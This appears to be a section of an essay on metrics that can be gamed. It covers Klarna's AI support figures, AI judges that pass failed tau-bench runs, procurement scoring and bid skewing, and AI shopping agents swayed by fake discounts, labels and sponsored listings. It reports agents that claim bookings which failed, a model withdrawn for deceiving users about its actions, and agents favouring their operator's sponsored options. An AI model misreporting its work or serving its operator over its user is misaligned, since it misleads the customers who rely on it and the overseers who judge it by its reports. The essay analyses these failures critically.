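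In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the cost-cutting had gone too far. He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was lower quality. He wanted customers always to have the option of a human. Klarna had started a pilot with two new remote agents, and hoped that such workers would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it already used through outsourcing firms, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carries the Bloomberg interview. The plan was mainly to change which people did the work, a smaller change than the retreat from AI that many outlets described. When Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, asked about the change, a spokesperson said "we're very much still AI-first".

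Siemiatkowski later said that the headlines had been wrong. OODA Loop quotes him as saying that the assistant was handling about 1.3 million errands a month, which had previously taken about 800 people. This is hard to reconcile with the launch figures, which equated 2.3 million conversations with the work of 700 people, about twice the workload per person. One errand may often take several conversations, or Klarna may have changed its calculation, but "the work of 800 people" is clearly a less reliable figure than it looks.

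By November 2025, Klarna had raised its claim to the work of 853 agents and $60 million in savings, according to Customer Experience Dive. It also said that satisfaction hadn't dropped. Its third-quarter spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million to $50 million in a year, but active users grew by 32% over the same period, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth.

Klarna's public position in 2026 is still strongly pro-AI. In its February results, Klarna credits "AI-enabled productivity" for lower costs, and it reports 49% fewer employees than at the end of 2022. That figure covers the whole company and doesn't measure support quality. *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), a Klarna press release from November, announces a personal assistant that finds and buys products and is separate from the support assistant.

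It is unclear whether a bad metric misled Klarna. Siemiatkowski blamed the importance given to cost, which is a complaint about the weights in a composite proxy. He didn't say that the resolution figures were wrong. Leggett said customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and couldn't handle more complicated questions, but average satisfaction could still be good if most questions are easy. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant in 2024 and found it underwhelming, but he said it passed him to human support fast, which is some evidence against the hidden-button story. To settle the matter, Klarna would have to publish outcomes by type of question, including what happened to customers who stopped replying.

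### Checking the database instead of the conversation

Developers can measure resolution much more directly in a simulation. τ-bench (tau-bench) is a widely used test in which an AI agent plays a customer service worker for a shop or an airline. The agent talks to a user and uses tools to look up orders or change bookings. It passes only if the final database matches the one a correct solution would have produced, so an agent that announces a refund it never issued fails.

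Such a strict test can fail an agent that finds a valid solution, because the test's designers have to decide in advance what the right final state is. In an invented example, a traveller holds a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change, and the designers expect the agent to refuse and leave the database alone. One agent notices that the same rules allow a full refund within 24 hours of booking, cancels the ticket, and books the flight the traveller wants. The traveller is happy and the agent has broken no rule, but the run fails because the database doesn't match the expected state. Training an agent on this score would teach it to refuse such requests.

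Someone therefore has to read the failures before trusting the score, and judge whether the airline would see the refund route as a sensible option or as a loophole to close. Comparing database states alone won't show which. It is also of little use when a good answer changes no records, such as when a customer asks how to descale a kettle.

The larger difficulty is that nobody at a live company has worked out the correct final state for each customer's request in advance. Vendors such as Zendesk therefore use a second AI model to judge whether a conversation was resolved. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes the same arrangement for a support agent that is free for now, though Atlassian plans to charge per resolution later.

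### AI judges that pass failed conversations

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tested how often such a judge gives credit for failures. They ran agents on τ-bench, where the database supplies the true result, and showed two judges only the messages, tool calls and tool replies. One judge had general, handwritten instructions. For the other, a model repeatedly rewrote the instructions after seeing cases the judge had got wrong and their true results. The final version told the judge to look for specific evidence, such as error-free tool use and a fulfilled request.

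Of 62 test runs, 52 had failed and 10 had succeeded.

| | General instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that the judge passed | 9 of 52 (17.3%) | 6 of 52 (11.5%) |
| Successful runs that the judge passed | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.6% | 77.4% |

Quinn and colleagues describe the improvement as "roughly half", but a drop from 9 to 6 is a third. The drop rests on three runs and isn't statistically significant. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the false-pass rates were far higher and almost equal, at 23 of 47 failures for the general instructions and 22 of 47 for the rewritten ones.

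The three runs show how a judge goes wrong. In one, the airline's booking tool returned an error because the payment amount didn't add up, and the agent told the customer that it had booked the flight. In another, the agent explained how much the customer would save by downgrading but never made the change. The judge with general instructions passed both with high confidence. It rewarded the confident final message, the same part of the conversation that persuades a customer to leave.

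The middle row of the table is more worrying than the false-pass rate. With general instructions, the judge passed 11 runs, 9 of which had actually failed. It passed about the same share of successes as of failures, so its verdicts gave almost no information about which runs had succeeded. A judge that marked every run as a failure would have been 84% accurate. The agent and judge were the same small model, with 7 billion parameters, and a current frontier model would presumably do much better. The results are a reason to measure a judge's accuracy before paying by its verdicts, but they don't give an error rate for Zendesk's or Atlassian's judge.

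Even a mediocre judge could reduce the gain from hiding the button, provided it recognises most successes. Suppose it reads the silent conversations in the shop example and passes 90% of the solved ones and 17.3% of the unsolved ones. The measured resolution rate would be 70.7% with the button in plain view and 72.8% with it hidden, compared with 80% and 92% when every silent conversation counts as resolved. Hiding the button would add about 21 billable resolutions instead of 120.

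That benefit lasts only while the judge's error rate stays the same. If the vendor then tunes the agent to produce more verified resolutions, the tuning will favour whatever the judge tends to accept, which may include confident endings. The vendor also usually owns the judge. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a marketing page for Intercom's agent, calls this an inherent conflict of interest when billing depends on the same metric. It recommends independent quality scoring and gives Fin's own "CX Score" as an example, saying the score covers five times as many conversations as satisfaction surveys. But that score is also generated by AI and comes from the company that sells the agent.

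### Waiting to see whether the problem stays solved

A shop can ask customers a week later whether their problem is solved. By then, they will know whether the refund has arrived. The shop should set the survey date itself, as with the purchasing agent's ratings. Satisfied customers may be more likely to reply, which is also a problem with recommender surveys.

A shop can measure repeat contacts without needing a reply from anyone. It counts how many customers come back about the same problem within, say, 30 days, though doing this properly requires linking chats, emails and phone calls. A high rate is a bad sign, but a low rate is harder to interpret because customers who have given up on the shop don't come back either. Hiding the button could even lower the rate if it convinces people that trying again is pointless. Klarna's 25% drop in repeat inquiries is therefore encouraging, but it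 would be stronger evidence alongside figures on how many of those customers kept using Klarna.

Withholding payment until a problem stays solved gives the vendor a reason to care about the later result. Intercom's rule for customers who return to the same conversation is a limited version of this. A tougher contract would cover every channel. But if only half of the customers with unsolved problems ever come back, the vendor still keeps its fee for the other half, and hiding the button still pays. To remove the incentive, the contract needs a penalty on top of the refund. If a share r of unsolved customers return and the fee is f, the vendor breaks even on an unsolved conversation when the penalty is

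f × (1 − r) / r

With a fee of $0.99, the penalty is $0.99 if half return and $3.96 if a fifth do. Vendors would probably object to a $3.96 penalty, with some justification, because customers also come back for reasons the agent doesn't control, such as a courier losing the replacement or the shop having an ungenerous refund policy. A vendor facing large penalties might raise its prices or steer the agent away from difficult questions.

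Auditing a random sample seems the best of these options, and the sample needn't be large. Suppose the shop with the hidden button has many thousands of conversations in the same proportions, and it investigates 100 of the silent ones. It will find that about 31 were solved, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Silent conversations are 32% of the total, so the margin on the overall resolution rate is only about 3 points, which is easily small enough to tell 70% from 92%.

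The shop can then pay for silent conversations at the audited rate. Per 1,000 conversations, it would owe for 600 confirmed resolutions and about 100 silent ones whether or not the button is hidden, so the vendor would gain nothing by hiding it. The auditors must check the payment records or call the customer, because if they rely on the transcript alone, they will make the same mistakes as the AI judge. They should also check some of the confirmed cases, because a customer who types "OK, thanks" when told that a refund is on its way hasn't received it yet.

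## Procurement: choosing suppliers by a composite score

Economists have used government procurement records to study what happens when buyers select suppliers by a composite score. After a bridge repair, for example, a government can look up what it paid, when the work finished, and sometimes how well the repair held up, whereas a support team can rarely look up whether a customer's problem stayed solved.

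In a tender, the buyer publishes what it wants and how it will score the bids, suppliers submit offers, and the offer with the best score wins. The economist Riccardo Camboni reports that in 2016, 72% of EU tenders above €150,000 combined price with other criteria in the score.

### Three formulas, three winners

In an invented tender for office chairs, the firm gives up to 50 points for price, 40 for quality and 10 for delivery time. Its staff have already scored quality and delivery, but they still have to convert prices into points. The table shows the totals under three ways of doing it:

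- "Ratio" divides the lowest price by the bid's price and multiplies by 50.
- "Range" gives 50 points to the lowest price, none to the highest, and a proportionate number in between.
- "Ceiling" sets a maximum price of £140 in advance and multiplies the share of it that the bid saves by 50.

| Bid | Price per chair | Quality and delivery points | Total, ratio | Total, range | Total, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
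| A | £80 | 20 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 41.4 |
| B | £100 | 35 | 75.0 | 65.0 | 49.3 |
| C | £130 | 45 | 75.8 | 45.0 | 48.6 |

With the same bids and weights, C wins under the ratio formula, A under the range formula and B under the ceiling formula. Changing the weights can also change the winner. If the firm keeps the ratio formula but raises the weight on price from 50% to 55%, B wins, and at 65% A wins.

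Real tenders are usually less finely balanced, but the formula can still change the winner. *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender* (Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij, 2017) collected 38 formulas and applied 27 of them to 382 real tenders, mostly run by Dutch public bodies. Any two formulas agreed on the winner in at least 62% of tenders. One pair disagreed in 33%, and each time the same formula picked the cheaper bid. The choice of formula can therefore shift the balance between price and quality that a buyer believes it has set through the weights.

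An article in Local Government Lawyer, a British legal publication, gives an example of the ratio formula, which its author says most clients use. Price counts for 45% and quality for 55%. One company bids 100 and gets 20 of the 80 quality marks, while its rival bids 190 and gets 50. The cheaper, lower-quality bid wins by 58.8% to 58.1%, even though the buyer gave quality more weight.

### When a losing bid decides the winner

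The ratio and range formulas are "relative", meaning that a bid's score depends on the other bids. If A withdraws from the chair tender, the lowest price becomes £100. Under the ratio formula, B then gets 85 points and C gets 83.5, so B wins, although neither offer has changed. Monckton Chambers' *Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation* (2015) works through the reverse case, in which a cheap new bid moves the contract from one of the better bidders to the other.

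Stilger and colleagues describe a dispute that went to court after a Dutch municipality rejected the winning supplier because its product lacked a promised feature. When the municipality rescored the remaining two bids, the supplier originally ranked third beat the one ranked second. The second supplier sued and lost, because the bidders had all known the scoring formula. But the appeal court said the municipality should have been clearer about what it would do if it excluded a supplier after announcing the result.

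Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues (2021), in *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders*, used 303 Dutch tenders to test buyers' frequent claim that such reversals are rare. Adding an invented losing bid could change the winner in about one in five tenders without a minimum quality standard. With one common type of relative formula, removing a real losing bid changed the winner in only about one in forty. The first figure measures how many tenders could be reversed by an extra bid, not how often this happens. The risk still matters because a supplier that stood to gain could arrange for a friendly company to submit that bid, a kind of bid rigging that Stilger and colleagues warn about. Portugal bans relative formulas in public procurement, while South Africa requires one for price.

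An absolute formula, such as the ceiling one, avoids the problem. It also shows what the buyer is willing to pay for each point, which here is £2.80 per chair (£140 divided by 50). C has ten more quality and delivery points than B, worth £28, but costs £30 more, so B wins. Anyone at the firm who thinks ten points are worth more than £30 can say so before the tender opens. Under the ratio formula, nobody can work out the value of a point until the bids are in.

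### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Even with a sensible formula, selecting the best score also selects for mistakes.

Suppliers who win on the lowest price can lose money even when their estimates are right on average. If five contractors estimate the cost of a repair that will actually cost £1 million, and their estimates have a standard deviation of £50,000, the lowest will be about £58,000 too low on average. If each contractor adds £50,000 for profit, the lowest bidder wins the contract and loses about £8,000 on average, an effect known as the winner's curse. Experienced contractors protect themselves by bidding higher, and they need to add more when more rivals are bidding.

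Paulo Somaini found signs of this correction in Michigan's highway auctions. Transport costs matter a lot there, and firms bid more aggressively on projects close to their own plants. Four of the five largest firms didn't bid lower when a rival's plant was next to the site, even though the rival would be hard to beat. This makes sense because a firm that beats a rival with such an advantage has probably underestimated the cost.

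The buyer has the same problem when it estimates the value of each offer. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. A blog post about the paper, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), and its comments point out that the two curses have a similar mathematical structure.

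If i is the option the buyer chooses and j is the truly best option, then the estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for j, and the true value of i is no higher than the true value of j. So the overestimate of i (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as the overestimate of j. The overestimate of j averages zero, so the overestimate of i averages zero or more. In practice, that average is above zero whenever errors can change the choice.

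Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper gives the size of the effect for three options. The paper's own figures for disappointment are mostly too low because of an error in the original simulation. Gaps and disappointment are measured in standard deviations of the estimation error.

| Gap between the options' true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
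| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment is largest when the options are equally good, which is also when a mistaken choice does the least harm. With 30 options, disappointment reaches about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Smith and Winkler recommend shrinking each estimate towards a prior expectation before choosing, as in the regression correction for the purchasing agent. A composite score complicates this because the buyer knows the price exactly but only estimates the quality. Shrinking every quality score by the same fraction does not change the quality ranking, but it makes quality differences smaller relative to price differences.

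A buyer can estimate the right fraction from its records. Suppose bidders for office furniture have averaged 33 of the 50 points for quality and delivery. Past winners averaged 41 points at the award, but only 37 when the buyer inspected the goods a year later. Half of the winners' 8-point lead over the average was real, so the buyer should halve each bid's distance from 33. In the chair tender, A's points go from 20 to 26.5, B's from 35 to 34 and C's from 45 to 39. Under the ratio formula, C drops from first place to last, and A wins with 76.5.

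This only works if the firm inspects what it bought and if its scores are right for the average bidder. The purchasing agent could correct noisier scores more, but that would mark down newcomers for being new, which may conflict with public buyers' duty to treat bidders equally.

### Bids that exploit the buyer's estimates

Random error is only part of the problem. Many construction contracts pay by the unit because nobody knows exactly how much of each material the job will need. The buyer publishes estimated quantities, bidders price each item, and the lowest total at those quantities wins. The buyer then pays for the quantities actually used.

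In the simplest example, the buyer estimates 100 units each of items A and B, but a bidder who has studied the site expects 150 of A and 50 of B.

| | Price of A | Price of B | Total used to pick the winner | Amount the buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even bid | 10 | 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Skewed bid | 15 | 4 | 1,900 | 2,450 |

The skewed bid wins and costs the buyer 450 more than the even bid would have. It becomes the more expensive bid once about 110 of the job's 200 units are A.

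*Optimal Scaling Auctions* (Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora, 2024) explains the incentive by treating the weights in the score as prices that the bidder faces. Taking 1 off the price of B improves the bidder's total by 100 but costs it only 50 in expected revenue. Adding 1 to the price of A worsens the total by 100 but brings in 150. So the bidder lowers the price of B, where improving the score costs it less revenue, and raises the price of A. This is adversarial Goodhart, and it doesn't require the bidder to make a false statement.

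The bidder does take a risk. If the job turns out to need 50 units of A and 150 of B, the skewed bid earns only 1,350.

#### Timber in Oregon and Washington

Athey and Levin (2001), in *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions*, tested whether firms do this. Firms in these auctions pay the government for the right to cut trees, so the highest total wins, and a bidder can gain by bidding high on species that the Forest Service has overestimated. Suppose the Forest Service announces equal amounts of Douglas fir and western hemlock, but a firm believes that 60% is fir. If it bids $50 per unit for fir and $150 for hemlock, its bid counts as an average of $100, but it expects to pay an average of only $90.

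The researchers compared the bids in 697 auctions with the timber that the winners eventually cut. The winning bid was skewed in the profitable direction in 58% of the sales, a small majority but too large to be due to chance. Winners paid about $3.50 less per thousand board feet than they had bid, and the average winning bid was $125.

The government mostly didn't lose that money. When the Forest Service's estimate of a species' share was off by another five percentage points, the gap between bid and payment grew by about $4, but the winning bid also rose by about $3.20. The remaining loss of $0.76 wasn't statistically significant. Several firms had inspected the same trees and could see the same opportunity, so they had to bid more to win. If only one firm had known about the error, it could have kept the difference.

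Bidders also skewed less than they could have, apparently because they disliked the risk. The Forest Service had rules against extreme skewing too, and from 1993 a bidder could not raise its price for one species too far out of line with its prices for the others.

#### Highways and bridges

Skewing seems to matter even less in California's highway contracts. In the 2007 draft of Bajari and colleagues' study, an item that ran 10% over its estimated quantity had a unit price only about 0.25% higher. California's transport department can reject badly unbalanced bids and may renegotiate the price of any item that overruns by more than 25%, so a contractor can't count on profiting from a skewed bid.

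The greater cost came from changes to the plans. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, estimate that adapting to changes after the award, including disrupted work and haggling, accounts for 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid. They infer this from how bids respond to the payments contractors expect for extra work. If extra work were pure profit, a contractor expecting an additional dollar for it would lower its bid by a dollar to win the job. In the draft, bids rose by about a dollar, which implies that each dollar of payment for extra work came with nearly two dollars of cost. This calculation depends on how well the researchers controlled for each project's difficulty, and they acknowledge that they couldn't observe the cost of the extra work directly. Still, it suggests that a highway department would gain more from improving its plans than from trying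 to stop skewed bids.

A buyer could eliminate skewing by asking for one fixed price. *Scaling Auctions as Insurance* (Bolotnyy and Vasserman, 2023) studies bridge maintenance in Massachusetts, where contractors skew their bids and winners skew the most. The researchers' summary for Microeconomic Insights, *The case for scaling auctions when spending on infrastructure*, reports that in simulations, switching to fixed prices would raise the state's spending by 42% in the median auction, because contractors would charge for bearing the cost of any surprise. Fixed prices would still cost substantially more even if contractors had deliberately caused every profitable overrun in the data. These figures come from a model of how bidders would respond, not from a trial, and the projects are standardised, with a state manager on site. But they are a good argument against abandoning a proxy just because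 people game it, since the alternative may cost more than the gaming does.

An easier precaution is to rescore the bids at several plausible quantities before awarding the contract, and to examine more closely any bid that wins only at the published estimates.

### What a low price leaves out

A score based on price alone omits everything that happens after the award. A change in Turin's procurement rules provides a test of how much this matters. Until 2003, the city had to award most public works through a rule based on average bids. Firms offered discounts from a maximum price, and the city discarded the highest discounts as unreliable, then chose the firm whose discount was just below a kind of average. Bidders therefore tried to guess what everyone else would guess, and the result resembled a lottery. After a collusion case, the city switched to awarding contracts to the lowest bidder.

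Decarolis (2013), in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening*, compared the change in Turin with similar authorities that kept the old rule. Winning discounts increased by 13% of the maximum price, but cost overruns increased by 6% of the maximum price and delays by 28% of the contract's planned length. On a €1 million contract, the city saved about €130,000 at the award and lost about €60,000 to overruns, before counting the delay. Decarolis concludes that renegotiation cancelled out at least half of the savings.

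Firms differ in how easily they can walk away from a contract. A firm that can threaten to abandon the job can bid a price that won't cover its costs if things go badly, and then ask for more money. Choosing the lowest bid favors such firms, as well as those that have underestimated the work.

The county government of Turin made the same switch two months later, but its discounts rose by only 8%, and the increases in overruns and delays were about a third as large and not statistically significant. It also spent longer checking whether low bids were realistic. The extra checking is a plausible explanation, but a comparison of only two authorities can't separate its effect from that of other differences between them. Decarolis estimates that screening the lowest bid prevents the decline in performance but gives up a third of the initial savings and slows the award.

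#### Adding time to the score

The buyer can also add the missing attribute to the score. When a contractor closes a lane, drivers bear most of the cost of a slow job, and the contractor's price doesn't include it. Some highway departments therefore use "A+B" bidding, where A is the price and B is the promised number of days multiplied by a daily cost to road users. With a daily cost of $12,000, a bid of $5.3 million and 70 days totals $6.14 million and beats a bid of $5 million and 100 days, which totals $6.2 million. If the department sets the daily cost below $10,000, the slower firm wins.

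*Procurement Contracting With Time Incentives* (Lewis and Bajari, 2011) compares Californian contracts from 2003 to 2008 that used the scoring design with otherwise similar contracts that did not. Lewis and Bajari observed that contractors finished 30% to 40% faster under the scoring design, and the gain to commuters exceeded the increase in procurement costs. Using a model, they estimate that applying an efficient version to every contract would have been worth nearly 22% of the total contract value, or $1.14 billion.

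Time works well as a signal because anyone can count the days and each day saved directly benefits drivers, so the score rewards what they want rather than a proxy for it. The score could still fail on anything it doesn't measure. For example, contractors could finish early by skimping on work that no inspector checks.

#### Adding past performance

Quality is harder to add to the score, because the buyer must judge it before the work exists. Acea, the company that supplies electricity in Rome, used each contractor's record instead. In 2007, after several deadly accidents, its engineers began inspecting work sites against a list of 136 safety and quality requirements. Some months later, Acea told its contractors that inspection results would soon count for 25% of the score in new auctions and price for 75%.

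Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023), in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, found that contractors met 25% of the inspected requirements before the first announcement of the new rule. That share rose to more than 80% before the first auction under the rule, and later to about 90%. Contractors improved most on the requirements with the largest weights, as one would expect if they were trying to raise their scores.

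Blackouts also became rarer and shorter than at comparable utilities, although Acea hadn't put blackouts in the score. This suggests that the pattern wasn't only a result of contractors pleasing the inspectors. Acea's water service, which the reform left out, neither improved nor got worse. The blackout records gave Acea an outside check on its score, and few companies in the AI cases had such a check.

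The improvement cost Acea almost nothing, which Andreyanov and colleagues attribute to competition. Under the old rule, a cheap firm with a poor record could win easily and keep a large margin. Under the new one, it had to compete with more expensive firms that did better work, so both had to accept less profit. The researchers estimate that fewer blackouts were worth €6.6 million a year and better safety another €3.5 to €5.3 million. But the contractors, who were worse off under the scoring rule, objected strongly, and Acea eventually dropped it despite these benefits.

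### AI that negotiates or reads the bids

These studies concern human buyers and bidders, so applying them to AI takes some inference. All the figures in the examples below are invented.

A company might have an AI agent negotiate with suppliers and judge the agent by the savings it achieves. The measured savings depend on what the company compares the final price with. If savings are the difference between the supplier's first quote and the agreed price, suppliers have a reason to raise the first quote.

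| | First quote | Agreed price | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | £100 | £95 | 5% |
| Second year | £115 | £98 | 15% |

The measured saving has more than tripled, but the company pays £3 more. Both the agent and the supplier's sales team appear to have performed better. If the agent's vendor charges a tenth of the measured savings, its fee rises from £0.50 to £1.70, so the vendor has little reason to question the comparison.

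Using last year's price or a market price as the baseline would prevent this trick, but it wouldn't show what happens after signing. An agent negotiating for Turin's public works could have reported the full 13% improvement, while the city kept at most half of it. The company should therefore randomly assign contracts to the agent or to staff, then compare what it eventually pays under each, including the cost of changes and late deliveries.

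Language models that score written proposals raise a different problem. If the buyer uses a widely available model, a supplier can run fifty drafts through it to see which is likely to score highest, something it couldn't do with a human panel.

Suppose that in the chair tender, a model's quality score for a draft equals the true quality plus an error that is independent for each draft and has a standard deviation of 3 points. A supplier that writes fifty versions of the same offer and submits the highest-scoring one gains about 6.7 points on average, while the gap between B and C was less than one point. Under the ceiling formula, that gain is worth £19 a chair, although the chairs are no better. Drafts of the same offer would actually share many errors, so the gain would probably be smaller. But a supplier could increase it by revising a draft in response to the scores instead of choosing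 among random versions.

Competition won't fix this problem as it did for timber, where firms that spotted an error in the Forest Service's estimates competed by offering more money, which the government received. When suppliers compete by polishing their proposals, the buyer gets only better-written proposals.

Hiding the scoring model would help for a while, but the buyer would do better to limit how many points a proposal's wording can earn. It can have the model extract specific promises, such as a ten-year guarantee on the frame, check them against documents or a sample chair, and write them into the contract with a penalty. It can also move points from the proposal to inspections of past work, as Acea did, because suppliers can't change those results by rewriting their proposals. Newcomers would then need a neutral starting score, or they could never compete with established suppliers.

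Bidders can also use AI for forecasting. In the Massachusetts simulations, contractors who knew the exact quantities in advance no longer needed to charge for uncertainty, which by itself cut the state's spending by 14.5% in the median auction. But when the model also allowed for changes in who chose to bid, spending rose by nearly 2%. Some of the contractors' wrong guesses had been saving the state money, and perfect forecasts eliminated those savings. Real forecasts will stay imperfect, so the effect could be smaller or reversed. A buyer whose suppliers start using such tools should watch its final payments, because winning totals may fall without reducing what it ends up paying.

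## AI shopping agents and the sellers who adapt to them

In late 2026, consumers can hand over their shopping to AI agents. OpenAI launched Dots, a personal agent inside ChatGPT, for Pro subscribers in September and opened it to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that Dots can sign in to websites with saved passwords. A related feature, Wallet, lets users complete purchases within ChatGPT if they approve them.

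Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions. Meta will then earn nothing when the best advice is not to buy. A subscription avoids that conflict, though it still gives OpenAI a reason to keep users pleased.

### What a shopping agent can observe

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a television. The agent can read the price, the star rating, the discount label and the delivery date, and it can record whether the user approves the purchase. It can't observe how often anyone will watch the television, how long it will last, or whether the user will regret buying it.

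Some evidence arrives after the purchase. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that notices a recently bought television on sale for $300 less and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. A refund corrects the price but not a bad choice of television. Regret about the choice mostly goes unrecorded unless somebody asks. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) describes a survey in which some consumers said they regretted following an AI's suggestion.

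Approval also depends on what the agent tells the user. OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had done. If an agent falsely reports that it compared twenty shops, the user's approval is a poor measure of how well it shopped.

OpenAI and Meta have disclosed little about the rewards they use to train their shopping agents, so a bad purchase is hard to explain. The agent may have misread a listing or skipped a check, which is a failure of judgement. Or its training may have rewarded something like completed purchases, in which case the agent did what the reward favours. The purchase alone doesn't show which of these happened. To attribute a bad purchase to the reward, researchers have to know the reward and compare the model before and after training on it. Most experiments on AI buyers test only finished models, so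 they show what the models choose but not whether a reward caused the choice.

### Fake discounts and unread labels

Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reports a test in which nine AI models shopped for Christmas presents over 6,156 runs. The models chose a plainly fake deal in 37% of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus was the only model that never did. If every model made the same number of runs (684), the other eight chose a fake deal about 42% of the time on average.

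A discount label is useful as long as shops cut prices honestly. But a shop can write "was £199, now £99" on headphones that have always cost £99. This trick works on an agent that treats the size of the discount as a sign of value, but not on one that compares the £99 with what other shops charge.

Visa also tested AI shopping agents on tasks such as buying a television. Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that they failed nearly half the time, and that Google's Gemini and Muse scored highest. This failure rate can't be compared directly with the 37%, because an agent can fail a shopping task without falling for a trick.

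An agent can also choose badly because it never looked up the fact that mattered. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested this in a simulated shop called Tool-Lab. Eight language models chose between coffee products and had to request each piece of information separately. Some runs charged a simulated $10 per request. Some runs gave the models a clear goal, the lowest price by weight, and others gave them a vaguer one. The table shows the share of sessions in which the models chose the product with the lowest unit price.

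| Goal | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

When the goal was vague and inspection was costly, the models often didn't ask for the package weight. Without the weight, a 250-gram bag at £4 looks cheaper than a kilogram at £12, although it costs a third more per gram. The models also often skipped the cents, which Wadi and Ma had put in a separate field from the dollars. Because that split is artificial, they repeated part of the test with a single price field, though the models could still leave out the weight.

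Part of the drop to 29% may be sensible. If a lookup cost $10, checking the weight of a bag of coffee would usually cost more than it saved. But the same models mostly paid for the information when the goal was specific, so they could find the cheapest coffee. With the vague goal, they had to decide how much the unit price mattered, and the charge seems to have swayed that decision. Real assistants don't pay $10 to read a label, but they do use computing time, and a company that rewarded its agent for finishing quickly could create a similar pressure to skip checks.

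### How much a label is worth

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues measured how strongly different features of a listing affect an agent's choice. They built a mock shop that shows eight products in two rows of four, and asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick one for a typical person. For each of eight kinds of product, they generated 500 pages, assigning positions and labels at random and randomly altering prices, ratings and review counts. Because the changes were random, they were unrelated to any hidden differences in quality.

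The researchers then fitted a formula in which each listing gets a score, a weighted sum of its features, and listings with higher scores are more likely to win. The models may not calculate any such score, but their choices follow the formula well enough to show what each feature is worth. Price enters as a logarithm, so the price increase that exactly cancels out an advantage is

exp(weight of the advantage / size of the weight on price) − 1

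For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label has a weight of 1.06 and price has a weight of 1.62. A seller who gains the label could therefore charge 92% more and still be chosen as often as before. The other figures follow from the published weights in the same way.

| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
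| "Overall Pick" label | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

An extra tenth of a star can easily be noise, yet it offsets a price two-thirds higher when GPT-4.1 chooses a product. This makes purchased reviews, the standard example of adversarial Goodhart, very profitable. The top row carried no information in this experiment. Real shops tend to put popular products there, so it may carry some information in practice, and favouring it could be reasonable except when the order is random or sellers can pay for their position.

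The effect of a product's position also varies by model. GPT-4.1 chose products in the left-hand column more often, while Claude Sonnet 4 more often chose those in the middle two. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top. A seller could lose many of its sales overnight when a developer updates its model.

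All three models were less likely to choose a product labelled "Sponsored". For a product with a 10% chance of being chosen, the label cut that chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%. But Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) summarises a study from Princeton and the University of Washington in which 15 of 23 models favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases in a flight-booking test. That study looked at conflicts between the user and the platform, whereas in the mock shop the agent's operator did not stand to gain from a sponsored sale. This may explain the difference, since a model could avoid a shop's sponsored products and still promote whatever benefits its own operator.

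People respond to labels and prices too, but much less strongly than agents do. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) uses ABxLab, a tool that alters a web page before the agent reads it. MIT Media Lab reports that the experiments covered 17 agents and more than 80,000 trials. In the human baseline, price differences shifted choices by 9.4 percentage points, rating differences shifted them by 5, and persuasive nudges shifted them by 9.9. Agents' choices shifted by more than 90 points in some cases. For example, Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper option by 93 points when ratings were equal.

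An agent's reaction to price can be stronger than a person's and still be what the user wants. Someone who sends an agent to choose between two equally rated staplers probably wants the cheaper one nearly every time. But a seller who finds a trick that works on the agent can use it on almost everyone who has that agent, whereas a trick aimed at people changes the minds of perhaps one in ten.

### Accepting the first offer

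An agent that contacts many sellers could save its user a lot of effort. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, a project led by Microsoft, tested whether agents use this advantage. In their simulated market, some agents act for customers and others for restaurants or building contractors. The customer's agent searches, asks questions, receives offers and pays. The customer's utility is

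value × fit − price

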